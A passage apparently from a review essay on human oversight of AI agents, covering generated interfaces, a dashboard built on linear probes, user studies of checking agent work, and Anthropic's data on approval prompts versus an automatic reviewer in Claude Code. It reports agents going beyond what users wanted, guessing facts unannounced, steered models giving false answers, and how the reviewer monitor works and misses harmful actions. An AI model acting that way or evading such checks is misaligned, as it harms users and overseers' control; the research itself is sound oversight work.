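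The Stanford system then tries to improve the screen. The model writes a scoring guide for each request, with criteria such as clarity, and scores several versions of the screen out of 100. It uses the best version and its evaluation to write new ones, and stops when a version scores 90 or after five rounds, which can take several minutes. The model's own assessment of clarity therefore helps determine which screen the user gets, before any user has tried it.

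### What preference tests measure

In both projects, people compared generated screens with other answers to the same request and chose the one they preferred. The remaining cases in each row were ties or neutral ratings.

| Comparison | Preferred the generated screen | Preferred the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Google: formatted text | 82.8% | 13.9% |
| Google: page by a human web developer | 35.3% | 50.0% |
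| Stanford, set requests: text from the same model | 84% | 12% |
| Stanford, set requests: text from GPT-4o | 69% | 30% |
| Stanford, people's own requests | 50.8% | 41.1% |

The last row is probably the best guide to everyday use, because 76 people brought 380 requests of the kind they normally made. A language model wrote the Stanford team's set requests, half of which were detailed and many of which suited an interactive tool. With people's own requests, the generated screen's lead over chat shrank to about ten percentage points. About 30% of these people chose the generated screen at least 80% of the time, and 18% chose chat that often. On the set requests, the generated screen did best for data analysis (93.8%) and worst for advanced AI topics (50%), where Chen and colleagues suggest that ordinary text works well for mathematical explanations.

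The Google raters saw finished pages, so they didn't have to wait the minute or two that a page can take to generate. Leviathan and colleagues state that their results don't account for generation speed. The wait matters more to someone checking when a shop closes than to someone who wants to explore fractals for half an hour.

People can prefer a screen without understanding it any better. In the Stanford study, people called the generated screens more professional and authoritative, even when they thought both answers were reasonable. One wrote that the screen offered sounder advice on market research. Chen and colleagues warn that the polish may make people overconfident in an answer that contains false information. Neither project tested what people had learned or whether they noticed errors, so people could have preferred an attractive page with a wrong date on it.

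*From Passive Consumption to Active Interaction* (2026) tested how well eight people understood mathematical proofs after studying with an ordinary chatbot and with an interactive version. They clearly preferred the interactive version but scored only slightly higher on quizzes with it (80.0% versus 77.5%). The study was too small to rule out a real benefit.

Generated screens seem to reduce back-and-forth. In *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), six reviewers handled bookings and similar tasks with either text or generated screens that contained the same information. They needed an average of 3.4 rounds with text and 1.2 with a screen. This difference is expected, since a screen can ask for the date, time and number of guests at once. The researchers used only tasks for which the generated screens had worked reliably, so the result provides little evidence about what happens when a button fails.

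### Showing users the model's picture of them

Another kind of screen shows the user something about the model itself. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues at Harvard (a separate team from the Stanford group) built a panel beside a chat window that shows what the model has inferred about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Each guess appears with a percentage, and users can change it and have the model answer again.

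The panel gets its information from linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. At each layer, the Llama 2 model that the team used represents a piece of text as a list of 5,120 numbers, x. A probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(x · θ)

Here θ is the list of weights, and σ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. To find the weights, the team needed conversations with users whose characteristics were known, so it had language models play users of different ages, genders and backgrounds. To estimate a user's characteristics, the system adds an unfinished sentence to the conversation, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and applies the probe to the model's activity at the end of that sentence. On conversations held back from training, the best probes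 were right 94% to 98% of the time.

An accurate probe shows that the information is present in the model, but not that it affects the answers. The team therefore also changed the model's activity as it wrote:

x′ = x + N · v

v is a direction in the model's activity that corresponds to, say, "male", and N is the size of the push. The directions came from a separate set of probes that the team trained on the model's activity at the end of the user's message. In tests with 30 questions per characteristic, GPT-4 could tell which of two answers was meant for which kind of user 93% to 100% of the time. Some changes were disturbing. The chatbot had suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the team set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it stated that there were no direct flights.

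Nineteen people, mostly students and researchers, tried the dashboard while they asked for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the displayed age, gender and education were right 78% of the time, well below the probes' accuracy on invented users. Averaged over whole conversations, the display was right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). Five people felt uncomfortable seeing the guesses, and seven worried about privacy. Even so, participants strongly wanted to see and correct the guesses. One said that if the model was going to have a picture of her anyway, she would rather see it.

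Nearly half the participants discovered biased answers by changing the settings. One man asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, lowered the setting for his socioeconomic status and got an eight-day trip. Three people got longer, more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. A user can change a setting and see whether the answer changes, which can reveal an influence that the model's displayed reasoning leaves out. The test isn't perfect, because changing a setting may affect the model more strongly than anything in a normal conversation does.

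Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to whether its guesses about them were correct. This could mislead them, because a chatbot can correctly guess that someone is a woman in her thirties and still get her flight times wrong. The study also used one small model and did not measure whether people made better decisions. The method requires access to a model's internal activity, so a company that rents a model from another developer may be unable to offer such a dashboard.

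### Should chat be the default?

The best argument for chat is that people can use it without learning anything and can ask for things no designer foresaw. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) summarises earlier comparisons, most from before language models, and reports that conversational interfaces take less effort to learn but are not better for every kind of task. It also cites a study of statistical work in which conversational agents did better than conventional software on every measure.

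In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), Figliè, Caputo and colleagues tested this trade-off with 134 managers in manufacturing and related industries. The study compared a chatbot based on GPT-4o with a dashboard of charts and filters, using the same factory data and three tasks of increasing complexity. The managers found the chatbot less demanding overall and were faster with it on the easier tasks, but both advantages shrank as the tasks got harder. Neither interface led to consistently more accurate decisions. In an earlier, smaller study by the same group, *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026), 12 people rated the chatbot more useful, two preferred the dashboard and six rated them equally.

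Figliè and colleagues attribute the pattern to what each interface keeps on screen. A chatbot finds a figure quickly, but a person comparing six figures must scroll back or remember them, and can't easily see where they came from. A dashboard shows the figures together. This explanation is plausible, but everyone did the tasks in the same order, so the managers with the dashboard may also have caught up as they learned to use it.

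The consultant with the Friday meeting can type her request faster than she can find the right menu, but she can choose among five free slots more easily on her calendar than in a paragraph of text.

Chat also has practical advantages over a generated screen. Text appears almost immediately and looks the same each time, while a screen that a model redesigns for every request may put the "confirm" button somewhere new. Chen and colleagues note that earlier self-adapting interfaces sometimes made software less predictable and reduced users' control, an objection Shneiderman raised in 1997. They add that generated screens may create barriers for people who use assistive technology such as screen readers.

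A designer can also keep the existing screen and put the help inside it. *Beyond Chat and Clicks* (2026) tested a tool that guides people within the page they are using. People with this tool completed 100% of tasks correctly, compared with 91.7% for people with a chat assistant and 79.2% for an agent working alone. The difference in accuracy between the tool and the chat assistant could be chance, but people with the tool were also faster than those with the chat assistant. Users guided within the page still learn how it works and can check each step as they take it.

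These results support using chat to start a request or look up single facts, forms when the system needs answers to a known set of questions, and charts or calendars when the user has to compare things. A system that combines these needs a way to determine when to switch. The Stanford system generated a screen for every request, including ones that didn't need it, and its developers suggest adding a classifier to identify the requests that do. By Horvitz's reasoning, generating an unwanted screen is a serious mistake when it takes two minutes to appear. A button under a text answer that offers to build the screen would barely inconvenience a user who doesn't want one.

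## Experiments: checking an agent's work and approving its actions

An agent's mistakes are harder to ignore than a chatbot's, because the agent may already have acted on them. Its user can check the finished work, edit the plan before the agent starts, or approve each action before the agent takes it. Researchers have tested all three, and in most of the experiments people let a large share of the mistakes through.

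### Errors people miss in finished work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a research interface to an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Users can edit the agent's plan before it starts, take over the browser at any point and run several tasks at once. The agent has to ask before doing anything irreversible. The trace of the agent's work lists the plan, each action and a summary of each group of actions, beside a live view of the browser and screenshots.

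In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. On the easiest, adding a pizza to an online cart, one of nine completed attempts went wrong. The participant in that attempt had also ordered two side dishes, and believed a log entry showing three items in the cart when there were two. When participants asked for every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, five of ten attempts went wrong.

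The hardest task was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents have their own prices. Two participants discovered this, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because she happened to be watching at the right moment.

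These counts measure the agent and its user together, so they don't show how many errors a more careful user could have fixed. But many participants found the trace long, repetitive, and hard to return to after doing something else. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

### Flowcharts, citations and specifications

For their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. A citation display explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met. For the aquarium, one requirement might be that the prices cover two adults and two children. The specification then listed the agent's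 assumptions.

Participants imagined that they were returning to a task the agent had finished, and judged whether its answer was correct. They could still open the full trace. The counts below follow from the percentages in the paper:

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
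| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

People caught the most errors with the specification and the fewest with the flowchart. But each display came with different tasks, so the errors shown with the specification may have been easier to spot. People also spent about two minutes longer with the specification, and extra time might help with any display.

### Why a reasonable process misleads

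Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that she could have followed a similar process herself. But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still get the answer wrong. In the aquarium task, a sensible plan is to find the ticket prices, multiply them by four visits and compare the total with the cost of the passes. The agent that guessed the child's price followed the same plan as one that looked it up, so a flowchart with a box labelled "get ticket prices" would look the same in both cases.

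Reasonable-looking steps are weak evidence that an agent's answer is right. Suppose that half of an agent's answers are wrong, and that its steps look reasonable in 95% of the runs with right answers and 80% of the runs with wrong answers. Seeing reasonable steps then raises the probability of a right answer only from 50% to 54%. These numbers are invented, but the evidence will be about this weak whenever most errors come from how the agent carries out its steps rather than which steps it chooses.

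A trace also can't show a source that the agent never opened. One participant said she could check individual facts, but not whether the search had been complete. The list of assumptions helps a little, because it shows the user where the agent could have made a different choice. But designers still need to give users access to the process as well as the list. Several participants found it hard to understand the specification without knowing what the agent had done. People using it went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citation display.

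### A faster interface that caught no more errors

The third study tested a combined interface that placed the requirements and assumptions beside the full trace and linked each one to highlighted passages and screenshots. A green tick marked requirements the agent had met, a yellow question mark meant it was unknown whether a requirement had been met, and a red cross marked requirements the answer contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers from an agent running on GPT-5, four with this interface and four with one like the original. Half the answers were wrong.

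When people correctly identified an error, they took 230 seconds with the new interface instead of 271 (Hedges' g = −0.65). Across all answers, the average time saved was only about 12 seconds (g = −0.29). Accuracy rose from 73% to 77% (g = 0.18), a difference of two judgements out of 48. According to the paper's averages, people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the improvement came entirely from rejecting two fewer right answers.

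Confidence changed more. When people missed an error, they rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one (g = 0.85). With so few participants, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to very large, and the new interface may not have saved any time on errors. The rise in confidence still makes sense, because if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the checklist gave it a green tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. A checklist would be better evidence if something other than the agent's own account determined the ticks.

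Participants in both later studies judged whether an answer was right or wrong, but real users also change their minds about what they want. In the first study, one participant noticed that the agent had found five of the six relevant recipes and decided that five was enough. Others added items to an order after seeing the menu. This is close to the intentionality gap, and it means that users will still have to do some checking even if agents stop making factual errors.

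### Editing the plan

People might do better if they got involved before the agent did the work. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six simulated everyday tasks, such as setting alarms, paying a credit card bill and planning a trip to Japan. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each step as the agent carried it out, some could do both, and some could do neither. Three of the six original plans were good and three had flaws.

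Editing lowered the average quality scores of the three good plans from 5, the top score, to between 4.3 and 4.8. In the alarm task, the agent reached the right outcome about 92% of the time when people left the plan alone and about 79% when they could edit it. Participants deleted steps 394 times and added them only 183 times, so they may have removed details that the agent needed. Editing did help with a currency exchange, where the original plan combined two transactions in one step. The agent always failed with that plan, and succeeded about 12% of the time when people could edit it.

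People were also poor at telling which plans to trust. Three of the six plans were flawed, so someone who trusted every plan would be right half the time. Participants who couldn't edit the plans were right 50% to 51% of the time. For each flawed plan, no more than 27% of any group judged correctly whether to trust it. As with the finished tasks, people seem to have trusted a plausible series of steps whether or not it would work.

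Approving the steps during the work clearly helped with one task, planning the trip. The agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request, and it succeeded about 5% of the time alone and 22% when people could correct its choice. Comparing an actual itinerary with the request is easier than predicting from a plan what the agent will choose. But approving steps also took more mental effort, and He and colleagues found no overall improvement in people's judgement of when to trust the agent. They used GPT-3.5, a very weak model by current standards, so the success rates are out of date. People may now be more likely to damage a good plan, because better models write more good plans.

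Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) designed *Cocoa* to avoid a strict division between planning and doing. It puts the agent's plan inside a researcher's project document. The researcher can assign each step to herself or the agent, run one step at a time, correct the agent's output and revise the rest of the plan based on the results. For example, she can remove irrelevant papers from a list before the agent summarises them.

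Sixteen researchers used Cocoa and an ordinary chat interface for tasks from their own projects. They found Cocoa easier to steer (a median rating of 4 out of 5, against 3) and about as easy to use. With Cocoa, they spent 34% of the session inspecting output, compared with 54% in chat, and spent more of it editing output. They didn't find Cocoa's results significantly more useful, and the study didn't measure whether they caught more errors. They may have spent less time inspecting because they checked more efficiently or because they checked less.

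In this session, most people gave nearly all the steps to the agent, partly to see what it could do. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week and kept more of the work for themselves, including close reading and deciding where the research should go. A short experiment would have given the wrong impression of how they wanted to divide the work.

Checking partway through can also save time. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment with 48 participants in which confirming the agent's work at intermediate points made tasks 13.5% faster than confirming only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. If the agent makes a mistake in step 3 of 10 and builds on it, a user who waits until the end may have to throw away seven more steps. But every check interrupts the user, so this result supports a few well-chosen checks rather than a prompt before every action.

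### One dangerous command among routine ones

Programming agents often require the user's approval before each action. In manual mode, Anthropic's Claude Code requires approval for most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. In auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a second model, rather than the user, reviews actions. Anthropic compared the two modes in August 2026.

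Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did programming work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The tester could approve or refuse it, and nothing dangerous ran either way. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automatic reviewer.

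The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the reviewer blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people refused only six that the reviewer allowed. The other numbers in the table follow by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
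| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having these testers check everything the reviewer allowed would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it missed, which suggests that some commands were hard for both. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, pointed out that the reviewer would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

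The table also suggests that letting people overrule the reviewer can be dangerous. If a product had shown these testers the 937 blocked commands as ordinary prompts, they would have approved 800 of them. A warning that the reviewer had objected might have made them more careful, but the experiment didn't test this.

### How much of this is fatigue?

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed the same. This pattern is consistent with approval fatigue and is some of the most direct evidence for it. But the announcement doesn't state that the researchers randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared, so testers who had seen 50 prompts may have differed from the others in some other way, such as by working faster.

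Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it would explain only a small part of the failure, because testers who had seen few prompts still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Shorter sessions and regular breaks might raise the average detection rate from 13.6% to 17%, but people would still miss most of the dangerous commands.

The testers may never have treated the prompt as a decision. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of how software practitioners handle permissions, warns that people may approve repeatedly out of habit or a need to keep working, rather than because their trust is growing. A product that treats 50 approvals in a row as evidence that the user trusts the agent could easily be wrong.

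### Can the experiment support the comparison?

With 1,053 testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points. The experiment's design raises larger doubts. An outside research company ran the sessions, but Anthropic chose what to compare. Anthropic also makes the reviewer, and it published the results in the announcement that auto mode would become the default for many customers.

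The testers also had no stake in the code. A developer has more reason to read a command that could delete her own work than one that could delete files in a stranger's test project. Some testers may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in the study could do damage. But they may also have taken extra care because they knew someone was evaluating them.

More importantly, Anthropic didn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, or how often the reviewer blocked the same ones. As the signal-detection example showed, a hit rate is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. The experiment therefore shows that the automatic reviewer stopped far more dangerous commands, but it doesn't by itself show that the reviewer was better at telling them from harmless ones.

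These problems could change the size of the gap considerably, but they probably wouldn't reverse it. To match the reviewer, developers with a stake in the code would have to refuse dangerous commands more than six times as often as the testers did. However, the result applies only to prompts that show a person a command to approve or refuse. It doesn't show how well the same people would have reviewed a plan, a finished change to the code or a description of what the command would do.

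### How an automatic reviewer works and errs

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, describes the reviewer and reports a different test that measured both kinds of error, including false alarms.

Claude Code allows many actions without a review, such as reading files, searching text, and editing files inside the project folder, where the user can inspect and reverse the changes later. A reviewer model checks almost everything else, including shell commands and changes to files outside the project. First, a quick filter decides only whether to block the action, and leans towards blocking. If the filter flags the action, the model looks at the same information again and reasons about it before making a final decision.

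The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't argue the reviewer into a bad decision. Magentic-UI took almost the opposite approach, showing people the agent's reasons, which they often found persuasive. Hiding the explanations and tool output also deprives the reviewer of context. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

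Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 ordinary actions from its own employees' sessions, and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets more harmful actions through. In a separate test on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the full system missed 5.7%. The 17% figure comes from real mistakes, but it represents only about nine cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, as in the earlier example, 100,000 actions would include 100 harmful ones. A reviewer with these error rates would catch 83 of them and block about 400 harmless actions.

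A false alarm is less disruptive here than it would be if a person had to resolve it. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. Claude Code involves the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This makes it practical for the reviewer to block more actions, although the agent might sometimes abandon the approach the user wanted.

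In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change to some code hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The reviewer may also infer agreement from permission the user gave earlier for a similar action. Tang and colleagues' rule that past acceptance doesn't count as permission would forbid that inference, but the reviewer still has to interpret ordinary sentences, and people rarely state exactly what they are permitting.

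*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the automatic reviewers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, for which the researchers could verify exactly which targets the user had permitted. It reports that reviewers do better with an explicit account of what the user has authorised. The three products also give their reviewers different information. Codex's reviewer can read shortened tool outputs and look things up, so it may be able to find out whose job the agent is about to cancel.

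An interface could help by prompting the user to set limits at the start, such as "only delete branches I created". The automatic reviewer would then check actions against a rule instead of interpreting a vague sentence. It would still miss any limit the user forgot to mention.

### A limit of people or a bad prompt?

The testers may have done so badly because people can't reliably oversee a fast and mostly harmless stream of actions, which would be a reason to have a model do it. Another explanation is that the prompt made the task too hard by showing them a command instead of its consequences.

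*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) supports the second view with an analysis of 290 incident reports. The researchers found that approval prompts usually show the command but not what it will do to the user's files. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file, and even an expert can't judge that without opening it. They conclude that frequent, uninformative prompts lead people to approve everything automatically, though incident reports can't show how many people with the same prompts avoided trouble.

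People can recognise many dangerous commands when they are looking for them. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports results from a browser game in which players approve or refuse an agent's commands against the clock. Over about 409,000 decisions, the average player missed one threat in three. That is far better than the testers' result, but players knew to look for threats, and about 34% of the commands were dangerous. Some players also did well by refusing too many commands. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one safe command in five.

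In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested plain-language prompts with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the tasks. The other seven, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond them. People who decided on every action themselves blocked 59.6% of the unnecessary actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

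| Experiment | What people saw | How common harmful or unwanted actions were | Share people stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Commands during programming work | One planted in each session | 13.6% |
| Wauters | Commands in a timed game | About 34% | About 66% |
| Yan | Plain descriptions of everyday actions | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

The experiments in the table differ in almost everything besides wording, so the table doesn't prove that plain language works. Wauters's players saw raw commands and still stopped about as many threats as Yan's participants did, which suggests that expecting danger matters at least as much as the wording. It is unclear how many of the approvals in Yan's experiment were mistakes. When every action needed their approval, 88% of people allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight, and many of them may have welcomed the call. Only 21% allowed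 it to announce publicly that they were travelling.

Other evidence suggests that people pay more attention to some things an agent produces than to others. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of single permission requests. Both findings fit the idea that the permission prompt is part of the problem, but neither proves it. Survey answers depend on what people remember and admit, and users may reject more plans because plans need changing more often.

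But better prompts may not be enough. In one of Yan's two attempts to ask people less often, a model approved eight actions automatically and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven unnecessary ones. People blocked 53.9% of the unnecessary actions, no more than when they saw every prompt. A day of 18 actions is probably too short to cause approval fatigue, so filtering could help more over a week. Even so, people can still approve an unnecessary action after a model has correctly sent it to them for review.

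In the other design, people set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left most of the decisions for later. They then approved two-thirds of the unnecessary actions they were asked about, and overall they blocked only about 40% of unnecessary actions. For private data, "never" would have blocked two unwanted actions without stopping anything useful, but 23 of 35 people chose "ask".

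Yan can't tell why people with rules approved so much. They may have felt their rules already protected them, or their rules may have sent them different actions from those the other groups saw. People in all three groups reported similarly high control, so a company that tested these designs by asking users how much control they felt would not have noticed that one design protected people less.

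An experiment could separate the effect of the approval prompt from the limits of the people reading it. It would show developers the same commands in their own projects, either as raw text or as a short description of what each command would do and whether the user could undo it. Harmful commands would be rare, sessions would be long, and the researchers would also count refusals of harmless commands. None of these studies did all of this. Their results suggest that people could do considerably better than 13.6%, but there is only weak evidence that people could match a good automatic reviewer on routine commands.

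For high-stakes changes to systems in use, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions. This is reasonable given the reviewer's 17% miss rate, but a user who has just approved 50 routine prompts is poorly prepared to do it. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts show whether the user can recover from the action, so that an irreversible deletion doesn't look like an ordinary edit. For reversible actions, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel, and an undo option afterwards. The consultant would then see few prompts, and would more easily notice the one about her client.

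## Observation: usage logs and field studies

The paid testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment had no stake in the code and little time to form habits. People who use agents for their own work have a stake in the result and more time to form habits. Usage logs show what they click, and researchers can learn why through field studies, but only from a few people at a time.

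### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on whole sessions from Claude Code, but only on individual tool calls from agents that customers had built on Claude. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message, and the researchers had no reliable way to join these calls into sessions. Privacy limits kept them from reading the conversations, so they used Claude to judge, for example, how complex a task was and whether a person was involved.

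People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does after a user's message until it next stops.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but in a different way. Someone who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing it, so she rarely needs to interrupt. Once she turns off the approval prompts, she has to interrupt the agent to stop a bad action.

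By the same reasoning, though, interruptions would rise even if people paid no more attention than before, because some interruptions replace refusals. Anthropic would have to count refusals and interruptions together to tell whether experienced users step in more often overall.

Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32%, and stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In another 14%, they had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons, they add context or correct the agent in about three turns out of 100. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on the study, notes that even experienced users let more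 than 90% of turns run without intervening. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and most turns probably need no correction, so this doesn't show neglect.

Other changes could produce the same pattern. Claude Code asked before each action by default at the time, so some of the rise in auto-approval may come from people finding a setting they would have preferred from the start. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Those users may have been just as attentive in December but had less to correct.

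### When the agent stops to ask

Claude Code also stops on its own to ask what the user wants. It does this more often than people interrupt it, and over twice as often on very complex tasks as on very simple ones. Asking more often on complex tasks is roughly what a system should do, under Horvitz's theory, when it is less sure what the user wants. About 35% of the stops are to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague request and 11% to ask for approval. These counts don't show whether Claude Code asked at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may be unnecessary and that product features, such as a mode for planning before acting, may affect how often it stops.

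For the customers' agents, Claude classified 73% of tool calls as having a human in the loop in some way. When the researchers checked its labels, Claude was nearly always right that no human was involved, but it sometimes labeled calls as involving a human when none was involved. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, although the company couldn't see reviews that took place later in a customer's own system. A person who approves everything without reading it would also count as in the loop.

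The share with some human involvement was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people seem to be least involved in tasks where an agent has the most chances to make mistakes.

Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to take irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. In a sample of nearly a million calls, that is about 8,000, though some may have been tests. The sample also gives more weight to agents that make many calls, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering. The data come from one company's traffic in late 2025 and early 2026, so they can't show how people supervise agents in a hospital or a bank.

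### Permissions granted in advance

People can also avoid prompts by writing rules. In Claude Code, an allow-rule lists commands the agent may run without asking. A narrow rule might cover only the command that runs a project's tests. A rule that allows any Python program is far broader, because a Python program can delete files or send data to another computer.

According to data Anthropic published in August 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one allow-rule by June. The company adds that 5% allow any command and another 43% have rules for programs such as Python that allow nearly as much. It is unclear whether the last two figures are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all active users, almost everyone who had written a rule had written a very broad one. If they are shares of those with a rule, about a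 quarter of all active users had written a very broad one.

Many people who appear to use manual approval see only some of the agent's actions. 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

These settings are better evidence of users' habits than the approval rate is. People approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, but if 97% of the actions are harmless, an attentive person would do the same. The 39% rejection rate for plans doesn't show whether people review those prompts carefully either, since a safe plan may still need changing. Someone who writes a rule allowing every Python program, however, has decided not to review those actions.

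Cursor, which makes a competing programming tool, reports that its automatic reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks. Only about 7% of chats interrupt the user at least once. Claude Code users reject a similar share of prompts, 3%, but they may not object to the same actions as Cursor's reviewer.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions under manual approval and under auto mode, which uses an automatic reviewer. It started with sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and included only those from users who had agreed to share their data. A model then scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Overwriting a scratch file would score 0 for severity, and deleting rows from a live database would score 7.

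Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level the company tested.

Users chose their own mode, so this is not a randomised comparison. Those who kept manual approval may have been working on riskier systems, where they wanted to check each step. Those who chose auto mode may have been more experienced or given the agent clearer instructions. In either case, the two groups could have had different rates of harm even if the modes were equally safe.

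The flagging creates another problem. The percentages show how much serious harm there was among flagged sessions, not among all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flag 1 in 100 manual sessions and 3 in 100 auto-mode sessions:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 100 | 300 |
| Flagged with serious unrequested harm | 6.3 | 7.2 |

With these invented flagging rates, auto mode would look much safer among flagged sessions, but serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode overall. Anthropic didn't publish the real rates, which could just as easily make auto mode look even better.

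The comparison adds to the experiment with paid testers because these people were doing their own work and the harm was real. Both results favour the automatic reviewer, and they have different weaknesses. Anthropic could settle the question by randomly assigning consenting new users to one mode or the other and counting serious harm in all their sessions.

### Who can direct an agent?

A person who can't read code can now ask an agent to write it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined how well this works by analysing about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude again did the labelling. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

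Claude rated each user's expertise in the task, not in programming generally. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if she specifies exactly which rules a script must enforce and notices the month-end case it gets wrong. A senior engineer asking her first question about an unfamiliar language counts as a beginner.

Anthropic compared sessions from the same month that involved similar work of similar value. A session counted as a verified success if the user seemed to have achieved their goal and there was firm evidence of it, such as passing tests.

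| | Novices | Intermediate users and above |
|---|---|---|
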